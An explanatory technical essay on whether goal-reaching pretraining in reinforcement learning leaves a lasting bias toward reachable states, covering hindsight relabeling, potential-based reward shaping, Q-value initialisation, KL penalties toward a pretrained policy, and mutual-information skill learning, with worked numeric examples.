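# Reusing Pretrained Goal-Reaching Policies and Values for New Tasks

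## What is pretrained, how it is reused, and how a lasting bias would show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Usually a designer writes the reward for one task, and the agent learns little else. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent practises reaching many different states on request, and the only feedback is whether it has arrived. Researchers then reuse what the agent has learned in this pretraining on downstream tasks, which are later tasks with their own rewards.

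*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data, describes goal-reaching as the counterpart of next-token prediction in language models. It needs no labels or domain knowledge, and it yields a policy that others can adapt later. An agent pretrained only to reach goals may also keep a bias toward states it can reach and control. Unless that bias fades during training on the new task, leaving saved time as the only effect of pretraining, the task's reward has to outweigh it.

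### Reward, value and policy

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t of its face value; the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under a given policy, and the Q-function Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

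Q(s,a) = the average, over next states s′, of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Learning algorithms use this equation as an update. They take one recorded step, compute the right-hand side from the current estimates, and move Q(s,a) toward it. The update doesn't depend on why the agent took the action, so the step may come from an old policy or another robot. Most systems therefore store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, designers train two networks together, a critic that estimates Q and a policy that learns to pick actions with high estimated Q.

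Training is online if the agent keeps gathering new experience while it learns, and offline if it has only a fixed dataset. An online agent that inherits too high an estimate of an action's value will sooner or later try the action and get a lower return than it predicted, which lets it correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so offline algorithms typically discourage actions that are absent from the data, often with a KL penalty, which grows as the new action probabilities depart from a reference.

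### Goals as an input

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, treated changing goals as a problem whose structure ordinary Q-learning doesn't use. Her algorithm, DG-learning, transferred knowledge between goals and outperformed Q-learning in a moderately large artificial domain with random outcomes. Two decades later, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, gave a neural network the goal as an input alongside the state. The resulting goal-conditioned value V(s,g) covers every pair of state and goal, and because neighbouring goals have similar values, it can generalize to goals absent from training. In a maze of four rooms, their network trained only on goals in three rooms and could then direct the agent to goals in the fourth. In an early example of the reuse discussed here, a network that already had goal-conditioned values learned new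 goals much faster than the same network starting from scratch. The experiment measured learning speed on new goals, which are an easier case than a new kind of reward.

Some papers give a reward of −1 for every step before the agent reaches the goal, while others give a reward of 1 on arrival, which discounting reduces the longer the agent takes. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention, so V(s,g) is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until arrival and γ^T counts as zero if the agent never arrives. If actions have certain outcomes, the best achievable value is γ^d, where d is the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from s to g. If outcomes are uncertain, the value combines how likely the agent is to arrive with how quickly it does so. At γ = 0.99, for example, a value of about 0.5 could mean that the agent always arrives in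 69 steps, or that it has a 50% chance of reaching the goal immediately and otherwise never reaches it.

### Hindsight relabeling

An agent whose only feedback is whether it has reached its goal may never receive a success signal during training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. At n = 40 there are about a trillion strings, too many for the agent to find the right one by chance. A standard Q-learning network solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight relabeling it solved up to 50. After an episode, this method treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, and the agent learns from that.

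Take an agent in a corridor of numbered cells. It starts in cell 2 with cell 9 as its goal, wanders for four steps, and runs out of time in cell 4. With the original goal the episode contains no success. Relabeled with cell 4 as the goal, the same four steps give the following estimates at γ = 0.99, once the updates have settled:

| Recorded step | Arrives at cell 9? | Arrives at cell 4? | Q for goal 4 |
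|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2, right, to cell 3 | no | no | 0.980 |
| cell 3, left, to cell 2 | no | no | 0.970 |
| cell 2, right, to cell 3 | no | no | 0.980 |
| cell 3, right, to cell 4 | no | yes | 0.990 |

The last step reaches cell 4, so its value is γ. A step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, where the best known action is worth 0.990, so its value is γ times 0.990. The unnecessary step left has a lower value than the step right from the same cell. The agent has learned the two-step route to cell 4 from a wandering four-step path, but it has learned nothing about cell 9.

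Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four sets of reached states to use as substitute goals: the final state of the episode, random states from later in the same episode, random states from anywhere in the episode, and random states from all of training. On simulated robot-arm tasks, states from later in the same episode worked best, with four or eight substitutes for each real goal. The researchers think the most valuable goals for replay are those the agent will soon achieve.

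### Where a tilt toward reachable states could come from

All of these substitute goals are states the agent has visited. When the substitute comes from later in the same episode, the relabeled episode is by construction a success. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, count this as a bias in the training sample. The usual way to offset it is to pair states with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset, but this creates many pairs in which the goal cannot be reached from the state, and they argue that such pairs degrade the policy. Their method deliberately favours reachable goals by training a classifier to recognise reachable pairs and sampling those more often. On one dexterous-hand task, this improved performance by nearly 50% relative to the baseline.

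Chowdhury and colleagues draw half of the critic's goals from the whole dataset. When they used success-only goals instead, success rates fell by up to 60.6 percentage points on tasks with deterministic outcomes and by up to 20.1 points on tasks with random ones. This is compatible with Yang and Pajarinen's finding, because their method also starts from randomly drawn goals and then reweights them. Neither method uses goals outside the states in the data.

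A goal's absence from training, though, does not mean the network gives it a low value. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that under one recent training rule, which learns only from pairs on a shared trajectory, every other pair keeps the value the network gave it at initialisation. The effect of these untrained values depends on the starting weights and on how the network generalises. The fourth room in Schaul and colleagues' maze shows that a network can generalise well to goals absent from training.

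A policy can also pick up the habits of its data through imitation. Some methods skip the value function and imitate relabeled trajectories, treating whatever the agent did before it reached g as the way to reach g. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that the resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to Q(s,a,g) times how often the old policy took that action. Suppose the old policy went right 90% of the time, and going left has three times the value for the goal. The imitator still goes right 75% of the time (0.9 × 1 against 0.1 × 3). In general these methods do not maximise reward, and more data would not help, because the error is in the distributions they imitate.

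### Reachable is not the same as controllable

A state is reachable if some course of events leads to it, and controllable if the agent can get there dependably by its own choice of actions. Relabeling can confuse the two. For example, suppose an agent trying to reach a ledge can either jump, which works one time in ten and otherwise drops it into a pit with no exit, or take a five-step staircase that never fails. At γ = 0.99, the jump has a value of 0.099 and the staircase 0.951. When the recorded attempts are relabeled with the states they led to, failed jumps become successful attempts to reach the pit. Only successful jumps are still paired with the goal "ledge", so the jump's estimated value is 0.99 and the agent will choose it over the staircase.

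An online agent has some protection if it keeps the original goal in the buffer alongside the substitutes, as in Andrychowicz and colleagues' method. An agent that aims for the ledge and falls will then store the fall as a failure. Recorded data without stated goals have no such entry. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022) also point out that an agent may reach a goal because of noise, and that offline training makes this problem worse because the agent cannot collect more data.

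A related error comes from chaining recorded steps together as if the agent could choose each outcome. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter that sends the agent with equal chance to a spot one step from the goal or to the far end of a ten-step corridor. A method that estimates a long trip by joining two shorter ones, and assumes the agent can repeat any logged step at will, estimates a distance of 2 steps. The value of the best policy corresponds to 6.4 steps, and more data does not close this gap.

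Their correction for relabeling multiplies each goal taken from the state's own trajectory by a weight, Q(s,a,g) / γV(s′,g), which compares the action's average outcome with the outcome that occurred. For a lucky jump onto the ledge, the weight would be 0.1. In practice they clip the weight to between 0.5 and 2, so the correction is partial, and they compute it from the critic whose errors it is meant to fix. Weights alone would not fix the ledge example either, because it contains no failures to weight more heavily. Those have to come from goals drawn from the whole dataset. A new task may therefore inherit a value biased toward states reached by chance, rather than toward states the agent can control.

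### From rating a goal to preferring a state

V(s,g) rates a goal that somebody supplies, so it does not yet amount to a preference among states. If the ledge scores 0.95 and the cellar 0.40, an agent with the cellar as its goal still heads for the cellar, because during pretraining it earned nothing for being on a ledge when its goal was a cellar. Schaul and colleagues explicitly set aside the "thorny issue of where goals come from", and the question of bias depends on that issue. A preference among states can arise only when something selects goals by their value, averages the value over goals, or drops the goal input.

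Goal selection is the clearest case. The agent's current state always has the highest value because it is at distance zero, so a rule that picked goals by V(s,g) alone would keep the agent where it is. A rule that combines this value with a task reward favors nearby, dependable goals. Some of this preference is justified, since any discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. The preference is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the task's own discounting justifies.

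Averaging values over goals is subtler, because it ranks states in a way no one specified. Take a corridor of five cells, all equally likely as goals, with γ = 0.9. The average of V(s,g) is 0.884 from the middle cell and 0.819 from an end cell. An agent that maximised this average would move to the middle and stay there. In a larger world, the same average favours junctions over dead ends. If goals come from the dataset, it also favours states near those that appear most often in the data.

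Dropping the goal input leaves a policy that blends the behaviours for all goals. If most goals lie beyond a doorway, this policy will mostly head for the doorway, whatever the new task is. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse such a blend as one of two implicit steps in imitating relabeled data, and find that it can make the policy worse. In their example with two tasks and one state, returns end up about 13% lower.

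Reuse methods differ in which of these operations they perform. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained networks on the new reward, with the goal input held constant, given a new meaning or removed. Reward shaping trains on the task reward plus a bonus computed from the pretrained value. One example is potential-based shaping, where the bonus is the discounted change in a function of state. Goal selection keeps the pretrained policy frozen and trains a second policy to choose its goals. Planning searches for a chain of subgoals, using the pretrained value to estimate how short or likely each link is.

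### Three things people call a prior

When researchers say that a pretrained agent has a useful prior, they can mean three things with very different consequences. A competence prior means that some behaviour is easier for the agent to produce. For example, an agent that can already walk to the door needs few updates to learn a task that involves the door. The weighting by old habits that Eysenbach and colleagues derived is a competence prior. An exploration prior means that the agent visits some states earlier than others while it looks for reward. A valuation prior means that the agent favours some states for their own sake and would give up task reward to be in them.

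Competence and exploration priors affect how an agent reaches a solution, and their effects should disappear with enough training unless learning gets stuck. For example, an agent that finds a small reward in familiar territory may never find a larger one elsewhere, so an exploration prior can have a permanent effect. A valuation prior differs because it changes what the agent pursues. Being able to reach many states is useful for almost any task, but an agent with a valuation prior would value it for its own sake. It would continue to give up reward to stay in such a position, even on tasks where the position served no purpose.

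### Four tests of a lasting bias

A lasting bias is a tendency, inherited from goal-reaching pretraining, that still changes behaviour after training on the downstream reward has converged. Four observations would be evidence of such a bias.

The most direct sign of a lasting bias is a difference from a from-scratch baseline, the same algorithm run on the downstream task without pretraining, once both have stopped improving. The comparison should cover the states the agents visit as well as the reward they collect, because two agents can collect the same reward while spending their time in different parts of the maze. The baseline also has to work. Without relabeling, the algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues used solved none of their three robot-arm tasks, and a gap from a baseline like that would be mostly due to the baseline's failure and provide very little evidence of bias.

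To measure the pretrained agent's bias toward states it reaches easily, an experimenter can place one reward in such a state and another in a state that is harder to reach, then raise the second reward until the agent switches to it. The result must be corrected for distance, because discounting alone favors the nearer reward. At γ = 0.99, an unbiased agent with one reward 5 steps away and another 20 steps away should switch when the farther one is about 16% larger. If the agent switches only at 40%, the excess reflects either bias or an accurate estimate of its chance of failing on the way. To tell which, the experimenter has to measure how often the agent fails.

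A more sensitive test is to give two states the same reward, distance and risk, and see which one the agent goes to. Across many training runs, agents trained from scratch should show no systematic preference, apart from any caused by quirks of the environment, which the comparison will reveal. If pretrained agents nearly always choose the well-practised state, they have a bias, but it could be tiny, because even a very small bias can decide between otherwise equal options. Being better at reaching the practised state would be enough to produce this bias.

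Finally, the experimenter can remove the reward and let training continue. The agent may simply repeat its last routine, because without a reward all policies are equally good and it has no incentive to change. It would be stronger evidence of a lasting bias if the agent left the site of the old reward and drifted back to junctions and other well-connected states. An agent trained from scratch would need the same treatment as a control, since random drift also leads to more time at junctions than in dead ends.

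Only the price test measures how much a valuation prior would reduce task performance, and only if that reduction stays stable as training continues. If it shrinks with every further batch of updates, the agent has not finished learning. Papers on reuse mostly report learning curves and final success rates. These results are useful for the baseline comparison if the curves run long enough to flatten, but they are hardly relevant to the other three tests.

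## When theory predicts that a pretrained value or policy changes the final behaviour

Whether a reachability prior still affects behaviour after training depends largely on how the pretrained network is used in the new task. If the network only initialises learning, theory predicts that its influence fades as long as the agent keeps exploring. If it adds a term to the reward, the best policy for the new total may differ from the best policy for the task, in which case further training brings the agent closer to the wrong policy. One family of added terms avoids this because the terms cancel out over an episode. Freezing the pretrained policy creates a separate problem, because the policy may not have learned some of the behaviour the task needs.

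A small example with γ = 0.9 illustrates these predictions. An agent makes a single choice, at the start, to go left or right. The left route takes one step to a state l, which the agent knows well from pretraining, and a second step through an exit with reward 0.5. The right route takes three steps to an exit with reward 1. Rewards are multiplied by 0.9 on the second step and by 0.81 on the third, so the left route has value 0.45 and the right route 0.81. An agent without bias goes right, and would still do so for any right-exit reward above about 0.56.

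### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that don't

Suppose a designer adds a plain bonus of 1 for entering l, hoping to speed up learning by drawing the agent to a familiar state. The left route is now worth 1.45, which raises the switching point in the price test from 0.56 to 1.79. Further training will not move it back, because going left is now the best policy for the reward the agent receives unless the right exit's reward is above 1.79.

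The problem gets worse if the agent can step back from l to the start. It can then collect the bonus on every second step by walking back and forth, for a total of about 5.3, so it never leaves by either exit. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a real case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

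In a 1999 paper presented in Klassen's slides, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. They proved that this potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof takes a few lines. Over an episode that visits the states s0, s1, …, sN, the discounted sum of the added terms is

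[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(sN) − Φ(s(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the first and last terms remain. If the last state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the total is −Φ(s0). The agent cannot change its start state, so shaping changes the return of every policy from s0 by the same amount and does not affect their ranking. Because the sum holds for every possible sequence of states, it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

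In the example, let Φ(l) = 1 and let every other potential be zero. Shaping adds 0.9 for the step into l and subtracts 1 for the step out. Discounting reduces that 1 to 0.9, so shaping adds nothing to the left route in total. The left and right routes are still worth 0.45 and 0.81, so right is still best. Stepping back from l to the start also subtracts 0.9 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

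Klassen's slides prove the theorem differently, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation to get the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. The new optimal Q-values are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same subtraction works for any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters in practice because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

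The theorem also nearly settles which bonuses are safe. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that only bonuses of this form, or equivalent to it, are safe for a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics. Other bonuses may be harmless under particular dynamics, but the designer has to check. Leaving out the γ removes the guarantee. With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus, the left route gains 1 on the way into l and loses only 0.9 on the way out. The net gain of 0.1 is too small to change the choice here, but it would decide a closer one. Rewards based on undiscounted predictions of the steps left to a goal have the same problem.

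According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses, which are simpler than potential-based ones but can change the optimal policy. Some designers want a bonus to change the final behaviour, for example so that an agent keeps states reachable for future tasks. But if a designer adds a pretrained value directly to the reward only to speed up learning, theory predicts a lasting bias in the agent's behaviour.

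### Why a raw goal-conditioned value can break the guarantee

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the condition on the last state matters, using an example with two exits. One exit gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, an agent next to both receives 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it chooses the exit with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. The leftover term γ^N Φ(sN) causes this, because the agent's actions determine which exit it reaches and when.

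Setting Φ to zero at the state where an episode ends fixes this problem, because the final step then takes away whatever potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ points out that omitting the shaping reward on the final step does not work, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier, in the states just before the exits.

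A pretrained V(s,g) doesn't automatically meet this condition. Suppose Φ(s) = V(s,g), where the goal g is the left exit and arrival is worth 1. The potential is then 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at l and 1 at the left exit. It is zero along the right route because the agent can't reach the left exit from there. Both steps of the left route earn zero shaping reward, so the route keeps its value of 0.45. The first step to the right earns a shaping reward of −0.81, which cancels the entire value of the right exit. The agent therefore goes left, and would choose the right exit only if its reward were above about 1.56. Setting the potential of the left exit to zero lowers the value of the left route to −0.36 and restores the correct choice.

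Under the other convention, where each step before arrival gives a reward of −1, the goal itself has a value of zero and seems to satisfy the condition, but the problem now occurs at the other exit. An agent that can never reach g has a value of −10 at γ = 0.9, and if the network assigns −10 to the right exit, that exit must give a reward of about 9.6 to compete. So the designer has to overwrite the potential at every exit, including those unrelated to the goal.

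Grześ's condition also applies when a training run cuts each episode off after a fixed number of steps, in which case any state can be the last one. If the leftover term is kept, the agent earns extra reward for being close to g when time runs out. Discounting shrinks this term in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, it is about 13% of Φ(sN) after 200 steps and practically zero after 1,000.

Changing the goal during an episode also breaks the cancellation. If the designer replaces g with h at step t, the sum gains an extra γ^t [V(s_t,g) − V(s_t,h)], because the last step before the switch adds the potential for g and the first step after it subtracts the potential for h. The agent is then rewarded for being near the old goal and far from the new one at the moment of the switch. Potentials can change over time without harm only if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added.

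### Shaping as a starting value

Potential-based shaping affects learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that its effect is the same as adding the potential Φ to the initial Q-values. The paper compares two Q-learners. One starts from some table of Q-values and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives no shaping rewards. Given the same experience, both learners change their entries by the same amounts at every update. The proof is by induction. If the changes so far are equal, the next error term is equal too, because the Φ terms that one learner receives as reward are already in the other learner's table.

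Within each state, the two tables always differ by the same constant for every action, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values behaves identically with either table. These rules include greedy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value; ε-greedy, which does the same but picks a random action in a small fraction ε of cases; and softmax, which turns Q-values into action probabilities.

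Using a pretrained value as a potential is thus the same as using it to initialize the learned values. Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any starting values if the learning rate shrinks appropriately and the agent keeps trying every action, so under these conditions the pretrained value leaves no lasting bias. If the agent stops exploring, the bias may remain.

The agent with two exits from the earlier example starts with a Q-value of 1 for l and zero for all others. It learns one step at a time with a learning rate of 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. It is greedy, but its two options at the start are tied, so we assume it goes left first. The table shows its Q-values after each trip.

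| Trip | Go left from start | Go right from start | Leave l | First cell on the right | Second cell on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, left | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, left | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, right (exploring) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, right (exploring) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5, right (exploring) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |

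The first trip corrects the inflated estimate for l, and the second corrects the value of going left, which had picked up the error. A purely greedy learner still goes left forever, because the correct value of 0.45 is higher than its estimate of zero for going right. Switching takes three exploratory trips to the right, one for each step of the route, because each trip updates the values only one cell further back from the reward. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 goes right by chance in 5% of episodes, so it would need 60 episodes on average.

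Pretraining is only partly responsible for this. A greedy learner that starts with all values at zero and breaks ties at random also gets stuck on the left in 69% of runs, because the left route is shorter and two trips are enough to give that route a positive value. The inflated guess raises the rate to 87.5%, and only this increase would be attributed to the prior in a comparison with a from-scratch baseline.

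The price test can also mislead here. Raising the reward at the right exit has no effect on an agent that never visits it, so the experimenter would measure an infinite price even though the agent's estimate for l is correct and it has no preference for l as such. Forcing the agent to go right a few times would distinguish such a preference from an exploration prior. If the agent then switches, the exploration prior was the cause.

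Exploration can take a very long time to correct poor initial values. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent must reach a goal region as fast as possible, initial values below the true ones can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic initial values keep that time polynomial in environments without randomness. A potential that is low in unfamiliar states therefore makes the agent slow to explore them, even though the theorem guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged.

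Müller and Kudenko show that learning can be sensitive to the initial Q-values even when the potential is the optimal value function. With this potential, optimal actions earn a shaping reward of zero and all others earn less. In a grid of 25 by 25 cells, the agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. A perfect goal-conditioned value produces the same pattern of shaping rewards for its own goal, as the zero rewards along the left route showed, so the same sensitivity would apply.

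### What a neural network changes

Wiewiora proved his equivalence for tables, where an entry changes only when the agent visits its state. He left continuous states and restricted representations for future work. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. As Müller and Kudenko note, the Q-value of a state the agent has never visited can change at any time during training. A pretrained estimate may be overwritten before the agent reaches the state, or it may survive where few updates affect it. The convergence guarantee for tables also doesn't carry over to neural networks.

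Loading a pretrained critic also differs from adding a potential because a potential shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, while Q(s,a,g) ranks them. This ranking determines the agent's first greedy choice, before it has seen any reward from the new task. In tabular learning, the ranking would fade like any other starting value, but it isn't potential-based shaping, so Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover it.

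The theorem guarantees little about finite training, as Müller and Kudenko's experiments with neural networks show. They shifted the whole potential by a constant, except at terminal states, where it stayed at zero. Such a shift cannot change the optimal policy. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent learned faster with unshifted or upward-shifted potentials than without shaping. With downward-shifted potentials, its performance stayed close to zero. This is probably because ending an episode then takes the agent from a very negative potential to zero, which gives it a large immediate reward for dropping the pole. This reward cancels out over the whole episode, but the agent has to learn that first.

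They saw a related failure with a table of Q-values, on a grid where every step cost 1. The shift that suited the ordinary steps also created a large reward at the end of any episode, including those that ran out of time. Some runs converged very quickly, but others got stuck moving in and out of the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off, and never reached the goal within the training budget. In theory, random exploration would eventually remove this strong attraction to an arbitrary cell, but it would look like a lasting bias to an experimenter who measured where the stuck agents spent their time.

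### The price of a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the optimal policy. Designers often add one to keep a new policy π close to a pretrained policy π0. The agent then maximises reward minus α times the divergence between the two, which is the average of ln(π(a)/π0(a)) over the actions π takes. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) describes the penalty as effectively a shaping reward. It isn't potential-based, though, because the agent loses reward each time it acts against the prior and later shaping rewards don't cancel the loss.

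The best penalised policy has a simple form. For a single decision, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a paper on language models, derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each action, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. This gives ln π(a) = ln π0(a) + Q(a)/α + a constant, or

π(a) is proportional to π0(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)

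Tirumala and colleagues explain that the same formula holds in every state when a task takes many steps, but Q then includes the penalties the agent expects to incur later. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form to work in control theory by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, and shows that the optimum is unique. Given the penalty, the agent cannot find a better policy by training longer.

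Under the formula, an action that the prior disfavours becomes as likely as the alternative when its Q-value is higher by α times the logarithm of the prior odds against it. With prior odds of 99 to 1 and α = 0.1, the disfavoured action needs an advantage of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46.

In the example with two exits, going right has an advantage of 0.36. If the pretrained policy goes left 99% of the time, the best penalised policy still goes left in 73% of episodes and earns 0.55 on average instead of 0.81. The next table shows how the outcome depends on α.

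| α | Advantage needed to draw level | Payment at the right exit needed to draw level | Share of episodes going right when it pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 6.23 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.12 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.61 | over 99% |

Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a policy that mostly goes left into one that nearly always goes right. To judge lasting bias, readers therefore need to know α, the size of the rewards and the prior's odds, not just that a method "uses a KL penalty". *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes a similar point about algorithms for repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, which can do very well on the penalised objective and still fall well short on reward when the penalty is strong.

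The right baseline for this test is an agent with a KL penalty toward a uniform prior. Many standard algorithms effectively include this penalty because they reward random behaviour. With α = 0.1, such an agent would go right in 97% of episodes, falling 3% short of always going right even without pretraining. The pretrained prior accounts for the further drop from 97% to 27%.

The penalty also rises with the number of unlikely actions a route requires. Suppose each of the three steps on the right needs an action to which the prior gives a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes this route incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, at every step. The total after discounting is 1.25, which exceeds the exit's value of 0.81. A prior shaped by goal-reaching practice would give low probability to actions the agent rarely needed for its goals, so reaching remote and unfamiliar regions would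 incur the largest penalties. If the prior gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward can offset the penalty for taking it.

The same arithmetic applies when the agent chooses among goals instead of actions. PTGM, for example, penalises a goal-choosing policy for departing from a pretrained prior over goals.

A designer can weaken the penalty during training by gradually reducing α or by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with a penalty of α lead to the same policy as one round with α/k, if the agent reaches the optimum before each replacement. In the paper's tests on language models, the score from the reward model used in training matched this prediction, but the true reward was considerably higher with replacements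 than with a smaller penalty. The final behaviour evidently depends on the path of training as well as its theoretical end point.

Tirumala and colleagues train the prior alongside the policy. If the prior has enough capacity and receives all the policy's inputs, it becomes a copy of the policy and the penalty no longer has any effect. To prevent this, they leave the task out of the prior's inputs, so the prior has to learn behaviour that is common to many tasks. Whether the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the prior is therefore partly a design decision. In fine-tuning without a penalty, the pretrained policy is only a starting point, and nothing in the objective refers to it.

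### The best starting point for an unknown reward

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies how good a starting point can be when the later reward is unknown, which is a separate question from how much of that starting point survives later training. It analyses mutual-information skill learning, which trains a set of policies, called skills, so that the skill in use can be inferred as well as possible from the states the agent visits. This training uses no reward or goal, and the paper's theorem is about these skills rather than goal-conditioned values.

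They describe a policy by ρ(s), the discounted share of time it spends in each state. Pretraining supplies a starting distribution ρ. When a reward r arrives, the agent moves to a new distribution ρ* that minimises

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where regret is the reward the agent misses compared with the best possible policy. The KL term represents the cost of moving away from the starting point. Theorem 4.1 states that the best starting point against the worst possible reward function is the average state distribution of the learned skills. Its worst-case cost equals the mutual information between skills and states at its maximum.

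The proof begins by applying the same exponential formula as before to states, which makes ρ*(s) proportional to ρ(s) · exp(r(s)). Substituting this into the objective and solving for the most harmful reward gives r(s) = ln(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)) plus a constant, where ρ⁺ is the distribution of the best policy for that reward. The objective then reduces to KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The best starting point is therefore the distribution that minimises the KL divergence from its furthest possible target, and by a classic result in information theory, maximising mutual information finds it.

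In an environment with three states, where the agent can spend all its time in any one of them, the best starting distribution gives each state a third and has a worst-case KL divergence of ln 3, or 1.10. A distribution that puts 90% of the agent's time in one familiar state and 5% in each of the others has a worst-case divergence of 3.00. By this measure, strongly favouring familiar states prepares the agent poorly for an unknown task.

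The worst case does not measure lasting bias, however. Putting the most harmful reward into the formula for ρ* gives exactly ρ⁺, so the agent ends up at the best policy and its entire loss comes from getting there. With a milder reward, the starting point has more influence on the final behaviour. If one of the three states gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, an agent that starts by dividing its time equally among the states ends up spending 58% of its time in the rewarded one. An agent that starts by spending 5% of its time there reaches only 13%.

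Whether that gap would last depends on what the KL term represents. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it could guard against overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward, or represent one step of an idealised learning process. The gap is permanent if the term is a permanent part of the objective. But if the term describes a single step and the agent takes more, each step starts from the previous result, and the share of 5% grows to 89% after five steps and to more than 99% after ten.

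The theorem assumes an idealised learning process in which the agent adjusts its distribution over states directly and exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues call their version of this process somewhat unrealistic. Real algorithms adjust a network's weights, need data to learn how those changes affect the states they visit, and make errors. The theorem therefore supports the idea that broad coverage of states is a good starting point, but it cannot predict how far a real agent will move during fine-tuning.

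The negative result matters more for frozen policies. Every skill the method learns is optimal for some state-dependent reward, but the skills don't include every optimal policy. Under a regularity condition, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, while the number of candidate optimal policies can grow exponentially. With 10 states and 4 actions, there could be about a million such policies and at most 10 skills. An agent that picks the best skill from this set will therefore be suboptimal for many rewards, and increasing the number of skills only adds duplicates.

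Practising one target at a time doesn't solve this either. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that learns an optimal policy for each reward of the form "1 for taking this action in this state, 0 otherwise", which is the closest their analysis comes to goal-reaching. In their example with three states and two actions, the later task rewards being in either of two states. None of the pretrained policies is optimal for this task, because each is trained to repeat a single transition. An agent restricted to choosing one of these policies would stay below a from-scratch baseline however long it trained, even if it had no preference for familiar states. Raising the task's reward wouldn't help, because the optimal policy still wouldn't be among the agent's options.

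## Actionable Models, a goal-conditioned Q-function fine-tuned for robot grasping

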